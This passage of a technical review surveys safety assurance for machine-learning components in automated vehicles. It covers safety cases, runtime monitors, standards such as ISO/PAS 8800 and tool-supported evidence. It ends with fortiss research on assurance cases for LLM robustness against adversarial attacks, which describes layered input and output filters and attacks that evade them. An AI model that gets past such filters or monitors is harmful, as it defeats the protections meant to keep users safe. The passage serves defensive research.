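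In the interview, Rueß had said that image recognition reaches perhaps 95 to 98% accuracy, but that recognising traffic signs in a safety-critical system requires significantly more than 99.9999%. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a network's error rate is at most one in a million, a team would need to run it on about three million representative images without an error.

Parts of the lifecycle still apply despite the objection. Hazard analysis, for instance, does not depend on the technology inside a component. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (2022) reports Salay's conclusion that machine learning could satisfy a large portion of ISO 26262. However, a team using machine learning cannot conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable just because it followed the methods for a given level.

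Rueß and Burton therefore wanted safety cases to focus on the product. The evidence should show that the system as built is safe, not merely that its developers followed good practice. As a possible basis they cited the "overarching properties", three conditions proposed as an alternative to prescriptive standards:

- **Intent:** the developers have properly captured what the system should do.
- **Correctness:** the system does this under foreseeable conditions.
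- **Acceptability:** it causes no unacceptable harm.

They acknowledged that certification did not yet seem to use these properties on a larger scale.

### From a safe brake to a requirement on the network

Rueß and Burton used an emergency brake to show how a product-based argument could begin. Let S be the set of situations known to be safe, which they call the safety envelope, and let EB stand for the action of the emergency brake. The brake must satisfy

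EB(S) ⊆ S

In words, if the car is in a safe situation when the brake system acts, it must still be in a safe one afterwards.

The brake system has two parts. Perception turns sensor data into a context model, a description of the objects around the car. The controller uses this model to decide what to do. To find out what perception has to achieve, the engineer works backwards. The weakest precondition, written wp(controller)(S), is the set of all context models for which the controller's action keeps the car safe. The requirement on perception is then

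perception(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S)

In a simplified example, a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and needs 25 metres to stop. At this speed, S contains every gap of at least 25 metres. Ten times a second, the controller checks the gap reported by perception and brakes to a standstill if it is 30 metres or less.

The car travels 2 metres between two decisions. If the true gap is 26 metres and the car does not brake, the gap shrinks to 24 metres and the car has left S. The controller must therefore brake whenever the true gap is at least 25 but less than 27 metres, so perception must report 30 metres or less in all these cases. A network that never overestimates the gap by more than 3 metres meets this requirement. The compact formula does not show that the requirement on the reported gap depends on the true gap.

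This derivation lets separate teams work on perception and control. If the control team raises the braking threshold to 35 metres, the evidence about the network remains sufficient, because the new controller tolerates every report that the old one did. If it lowers the threshold to 28 metres, the tolerable error shrinks to 1 metre and the perception team has to check the network again. (In their formula for such updates, Rueß and Burton print the inclusion the wrong way round.)

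The method needs a definition of S, and they conceded that engineers know very little about how to construct safety envelopes systematically. It also does not prove that a network meets its requirement. For the remaining doubt they proposed probabilities. If faulty perception is the only possible cause of a system failure, then

P(Failure) = P(Failure | Faulty) × P(Faulty)

Suppose the network violates its requirement in one of 10,000 encounters, and one in ten of these violations makes the car unsafe. The system then fails once in 100,000 encounters. Both rates are hard to estimate. Rueß and Burton warned that the usual ways of calculating confidence in an assurance case can give implausible results. They recommended a systematic search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

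### A conventional channel beside the AI

Engineers can keep ISO 26262 and avoid most of this by adding a conventional controller that they know to be safe, and a monitor that switches to it whenever the AI's output would be dangerous. This is called a Simplex architecture. They develop the monitor, the switch and the safe controller by established methods, so the safety of the car no longer depends on the AI.

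Rueß and Burton replied that this approach fits only a rather small class of automated systems with some machine learning added. They called such approaches "not future proof" because they do not support autonomy and learning in operation, which Rueß and Burton regard as the key features of AI systems. Their objection concerns what future systems should be able to do, so it gives a manufacturer of today's emergency brakes little reason to reject a safe channel.

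Perception is a more serious problem for the monitor, which needs the pedestrian's position to check whether an action is dangerous. If it gets the position from the same network, it shares the network's errors. Conventional methods could supply the position instead, but if they could find pedestrians reliably, the car would hardly need the network.

Monitoring has nevertheless remained important. Rueß and Burton themselves called runtime verification essential for safe AI. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts verified monitors around learned perception among the most promising research directions, if engineers can prove a limit on how many dangerous errors the monitors miss.

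### The standards as of late 2026

The standards have changed considerably since 2020. In 2024, ISO filled the most obvious gap by publishing ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before a full standard.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Full standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |
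| ISO 26262 | ISO is drafting replacements for the 2018 edition; part 1 was a working draft in March 2026, and part 8 has reached the later stage of a draft international standard |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | All six parts available since 2023; VDE issued new editions of part 3, part 4 and part 5 in July 2025, while the 2021 editions of part 2 and part 6 remain current |

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. ISO states that the document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing safety claim. According to the 2026 survey, it calls for a lifecycle like that of ISO 26262, with explicit requirements for data management, training and runtime monitoring. Putzer and Wozniak had asked for much of this in 2020, but the similarity does not show that ISO drew on their work.

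ISO/PAS 8800 now provides the guidance on AI in road vehicles that ISO 26262 lacked. It does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so a developer still needs something like an AI Blueprint for those. The VDE rule has a separate part for the solution level, which was meant to address the open environment.

Measurement has advanced least. The survey reports that formal verification is still computationally intractable for the large networks in modern perception systems, so developers have to rely on statistical tests and runtime monitors. They have difficulty arguing rigorously that these cover enough of what can happen on the road.

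## Assurance cases that are updated when the system changes, 2020–2026

In the last phase of Putzer and Wozniak's lifecycle, the manufacturer corrects the system after release. Each correction leaves the safety case describing the old version of the system. According to Cârlan and co-authors, under ISO 26262 and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, engineers should first identify which parts of the safety case the change affects, then revise those parts.

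Both steps are harder with a neural network. When a programmer edits one function, engineers can trace which other parts of the program use it, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, a University of York paper, warns that even a small change in the data may affect the model in ways nobody can predict. A retrained pedestrian detector could improve at dusk and get worse in rain. Engineers therefore can't rely on the old network's test results for the new one, and a monitor of the kind Cheng and colleagues built would still hold activation patterns from the old network. According to the York paper, current practice is to repeat the full assessment and write a new safety case.

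A changed requirement can invalidate a safety case even if the network stays the same. If a manufacturer raises the required pedestrian detection distance from 40 metres to 60, the test results at 40 metres are still correct, but they don't show that the car meets the new requirement.

### Checkable safety cases

ExplicitCase could mark far too much of an argument after a change, because its claims were ordinary sentences and it had little information about which changes mattered to which claim. In *FASTEN.Safe*, Cârlan and Ratiu (2020) gave claims types. A "hazard mitigation" goal must refer to one entry in the hazard list. A strategy that argues over all hazards must refer to the whole list, and only goals about hazards can be placed under it.

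Their example is a car's airbag. The argument contains no goals for two hazards on the hazard list, H3 and H4, and the editor reports both as errors. An engineer can also start the NuSMV model checker directly from the argument to check the system model against a formal property, such as that the airbag inflates only after a collision. The result appears in the solution element, and the editor marks it as outdated if someone later changes the model or the claim.

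*Checkable Safety Cases*, by Cârlan of fortiss and co-authors at Continental, Siemens and Mälardalen University in Sweden, extended the idea to a system that drives a car through urban intersections. Each type of claim has consistency criteria, which define how a particular change in the engineering models affects it. One criterion requires a complete argument. If a strategy s argues over a list of requirements R, then

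∀ r ∈ R ∃ g: s → g and link(g) = r

In words, for every requirement r in the list, the strategy must have a goal g beneath it that refers to r. The software tests this each time someone adds a requirement. The paper works through several changes:

| Change to the intersection system | Warning |
|---|---|
| Delete the requirement to detect small objects and potholes | A goal refers to a requirement that no longer exists |
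| Add a requirement after choosing cameras for short-range sensing | No goal argues that the system satisfies it |
| Add a requirement that does not derive from the safety goal on detection | The requirement cannot support that safety goal |
| Replace "medium range" with "long range" in a sensing requirement | The verification result is outdated |

These warnings are more precise than a diagram full of yellow boxes, and they point to a repair, but it can be the wrong one. The developers deleted the pothole requirement because detecting such small things hindered the system's performance. An engineer can clear the warning by deleting the matching goal, which makes the argument consistent again. However, the car still does not detect potholes, and a person has to decide whether that is acceptable.

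Cârlan and co-authors had automated checks for five kinds of change, but not yet the comparison with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. They also named obstacles to use in industry. Many companies keep requirements and hazard lists as plain text, spread over tools that do not exchange data, and a company might have to qualify the checking tool before relying on it.

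There is little evidence of practical benefit. Cârlan and Ratiu collected feedback from safety engineers who had used the tool in automotive projects. The engineers valued the immediate warnings, but nobody counted the mistakes the tool caught or the hours it saved. fortiss' *Fasten* page describes the wider platform as a research prototype, with some functions validated only in a laboratory and others demonstrated in an industrially relevant environment.

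### A changed environment for a pedestrian detector

NuSMV checks models of conventional components. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) addresses a learned component, a pedestrian detector for automated driving. Cârlan, then at fortiss, wrote it with three co-authors from Bosch, Mälardalen University and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. The work was part of the KI Absicherung project.

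They dealt with arguments that the development data are sufficient. Their method starts from a change in the input space, the range of situations the detector has to handle. It assesses qualitatively and quantitatively how the change affects the datasets and performance requirements, then recommends what the safety engineer should do. If a manufacturer extended a car's operation from daylight to dusk, for example, such an analysis could show that the datasets have too few dusk images and that the detection target was set for daylight.

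The method is semi-automated, so the engineer still decides. It addresses only the argument about data, so after collecting the dusk images and retraining the detector, the team still has to test whether the new network recognises people well enough.

### Signed claims

The evidence for one car often comes from several companies, but common notations such as GSN can't express which company stands behind which claim. *CyberGSN* (Beyene and Cârlan, 2021) proposed a formal language for safety cases in which each party can digitally sign its part. A related logic, Cyberlogic, dates back to a 2003 talk and is described more fully in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (Ruess and Shankar, 2023). (Ruess is Harald Rueß of fortiss, and Shankar works at SRI International, an American research institute.) In Cyberlogic, K ▷ φ means that party K attests to statement φ. K signs φ with a private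 key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The logic deliberately has no rule for inferring φ from K ▷ φ. If a supplier signs the statement "the detector meets its requirement", the signature establishes who made the claim, but the detector may still fail.

### ETB2 and the valet parking system

Checkable safety cases show an engineer what has gone out of date. The Evidential Tool Bus 2 (ETB2) also runs the tools that produce new evidence. According to fortiss' *Evidential Tool Bus* page, ETB2 expresses the policies of a safety argument in Cyberlogic and executes them as logic programs, which can run on several organisations' computers. fortiss' *Evidential Toolbus 2* page describes a query processor that receives a claim to establish and finds suitable tools and workflows, a database that stores the resulting claims, and a tamper-resistant repository that holds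 the evidence.

The most detailed published example with a learned component comes from FOCETA, an EU project on engineering autonomous systems that can change after release. The project ran from October 2020 to September 2023, according to fortiss' *FOCETA* page. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) applied ETB to the project's automated valet parking system. Three of them worked at fortiss and two at DENSO.

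The driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the system parks it. A planning component computes a path to a free space, a control component follows the path, and an object detector, which is the learned part, looks for obstacles. If the detector reports something within the safety distance, the control component triggers the emergency brake. The main safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian.

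The team first drew an argument pattern in a notation based on GSN. Goal 1, that the parking system is safe, rests on three others:

- **Goal 2:** the requirements are valid (goal 6) and engineers have expressed them formally (goal 7).
- **Goal 3:** the components are safe, with separate goals for detection (goal 8), planning (goal 9) and control (goal 10).
- **Goal 4:** the system as a whole is safe, on the basis of scenario testing (goal 11), security monitoring (goal 12), and monitoring and enforcement during operation (goal 13).

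Four further goals cover the detector's data, model, verification and behaviour in operation. For these, the team built on earlier patterns for machine learning, including AMLAS and the fortiss pattern of 2020.

Next, the team translated the pattern into Datalog, a language in which a program consists of logical rules. With shortened names, the rule for goal 2 is

G2(Reqs, Specs) :- G6(Reqs), G7(Reqs, Specs)

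The sign ":-" means "if". *Reqs* stands for the requirements in ordinary language and *Specs* for their formal versions. ETB works from left to right. It takes the requirements and tries to establish goal 6, then goal 7, which produces the formal specifications. If both succeed, goal 2 holds, and the specifications become an input for goals 3 and 4.

Tools, rather than further goals, support the lowest-level goals in the argument. Goal 11 uses OpenSBT, which searches simulated driving scenarios for ones in which the system fails. A small program called a wrapper gives OpenSBT the system, the formal specifications and the operational design domain. OpenSBT returns the failing scenarios with recordings of the position and speed of each vehicle and person. The wrapper saves these files as evidence and adds a claim to the database.

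### What has to run again

Because the rules name the inputs of every goal, ETB can work out which goals a change affects. Sorokin and colleagues demonstrated this with a changed requirement:

| Goals | Why the change matters | What ETB does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 7 | They use the requirements directly | Always runs them again |
| 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | They use the formal specifications that goal 7 produces | Runs them again only if those specifications have changed |

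If an engineer only rewords a requirement, goal 7 may produce the same formal specification, and ETB can then keep the evidence about detection, planning and control. If the engineer changes the requirement so that the car must stop at least a metre from any pedestrian, the specification changes and the second group has to run again. Goals 11, 12 and 13 also take the specifications as input, so the same reasoning applies to them, although the paper's list ends at goal 10. Avoiding an unnecessary run of goal 11 would matter most in practice, because OpenSBT needs a resource-intensive simulation.

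The paper does not work through another kind of change, retraining the detector. In the printed rules, the training and test datasets are inputs to goals 1, 3 and 8. Goal 4 takes the complete system as input but not the datasets. An engineer who registers only new datasets would therefore renew the evidence about the detector but could keep the old simulation results, even though a different detector now controls the emergency brake. To avoid this, the engineer would have to register the system as changed too, or add the missing dependency to the rules.

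### What a completed run establishes

At the end of a run, ETB returns either the full list of claims or the step that failed. In this study, a step fails if a goal cannot be established or a tool returns no result. An unfavorable result from a tool does not by itself count as a failure.

The evidence for Goal 11 is a list of scenarios in which the car performed dangerously. Neither the printed rules nor the wrapper requires this list to be empty, so ETB could store the claim that the parking system is safe with recordings of simulated collisions as part of its evidence. An engineer could add a rule that rejects any list that is not empty, but an empty list would mean only that OpenSBT had found no failure. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established how confident one can be that no further failing tests exist.

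The wrapper printed in the paper reads the operational design domain from the argument that holds the formal specifications. This mistake may be only in the printed code, but if the tool accepted the wrong file, the run would still end with a new claim.

People also write and validate the rules by hand. If they forget a subgoal, ETB will omit it after every update. The translation used only the goals and strategies of GSN and the arrows between them, so it left out the assumptions on which an argument like the emergency brake's depends. Sorokin and colleagues found the manual work manageable for simple workflows but expected a complete case to need many more nodes. They described their experience as preliminary and presented fragments of a safety case. Their future work was to connect the remaining tools, generate the rules from GSN diagrams and add arguments about confidence. They reported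 no measurements of the time or cost saved.

ETB2 has had a broader trial in aviation. fortiss' *Case study Certibus* describes its use in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to speed up software certification. A consortium led by SRI International combined 12 analysis tools and more than 50 evidence requirements, and tested the result on a real drone platform under realistic attack scenarios. *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates ETB2 on an industrial aviation workflow. Both provide better evidence that ETB2 can coordinate many tools than the parking study does. Neither description mentions a learned component, so they add little about how to keep evidence for a neural network current. fortiss lists argument patterns and suitable evidence for learned components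 among the aims of the ETB2 project.

### Assurance cases for language models

A separate group at fortiss, led by Tomas Bueno Momcilovic and Dian Balta, worked with IBM Research Europe on large language models. They wanted to argue that an application is robust to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that make the model produce harmful or unintended output. Such an argument can fail without any change to the system if someone discovers a new attack.

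The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, added another reason to write assurance cases. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) identified 23 duties in the Act related to safety, security or robustness. Article 15(5), for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against adversarial attacks. Many of the duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", which no technical standards defined at the time. A provider would have to explain why its protection was appropriate for a particular use, and could do so in an assurance case.

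Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, divided the possible protections into five layers:

1. **The user interface**, with access controls and warnings.
2. **Input checks**, which stop suspicious prompts before they reach the model.
3. **The model itself**, which developers can train to refuse harmful requests.
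4. **Output checks**, which stop harmful answers before they reach the user.
5. **Use of the output**, for example running generated code in an isolated environment first.

A further layer, which includes the assurance cases, manages the other five. Developers use it to evaluate the protections, investigate incidents and report to users and authorities.

The group used an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and their relations, to connect an argument with what researchers know about attacks. It stores facts as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) linked two networks of such statements in *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation*. One describes attacks and defences, including how often each attack succeeded against a given model. The other contains the goals, strategies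 and evidence of the assurance case, with attacks entered as counterclaims.

Suppose a goal relies on an input filter, and an attack gets past that filter half the time in a new experiment. An engineer enters the attack's new success rate, and a query can then find the goals that rely on the filter. The engineer might tighten the filter at once, test it against harmless and hostile prompts over the following weeks, and have the model retrained later. The argument would record which of these defences was in place.

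The group sketched two cases. The first concerns computer code, such as translating a function from C++ to Python. Its evidence includes checks for known security flaws and tests that the translation behaves like the original. It also includes a counterclaim that attackers might exploit complex edge cases these protections miss. The second case concerns ordinary language and separates manually written attacks from automatically generated ones. Its evidence comes mainly from filters that look for suspicious patterns or rephrase the input. This makes it weaker than the first, because software can run code and compare the results but has no comparable test for whether a paragraph is harmful.

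The top goal in both cases is robustness, but the group expected some attacks to succeed and held that the argument's strength depends on how well developers respond. A claim that developers detect and repair failures within a stated time would fit that position better than a general claim of robustness, and would be easier to check.

In *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) described an early prototype with simple attack detectors, a graph database for the argument and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They published no detection rates and postponed evaluation with developers and auditors. They wrote the arguments and ontologies by hand, and recognised that this was a limitation when laws, systems or attacks change. Their assurance cases apply only to models that are not trained further, because new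 training would require new evidence about how well the protections work.

The ontology has since become a tool for assurance cases in general. Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) presented OntoGSN, a three-layer framework from fortiss and Mälardalen University. They argued that the meaning of an assurance case is often implicit and tied to one tool, and that existing editors keep the argument separate from the models of the system.
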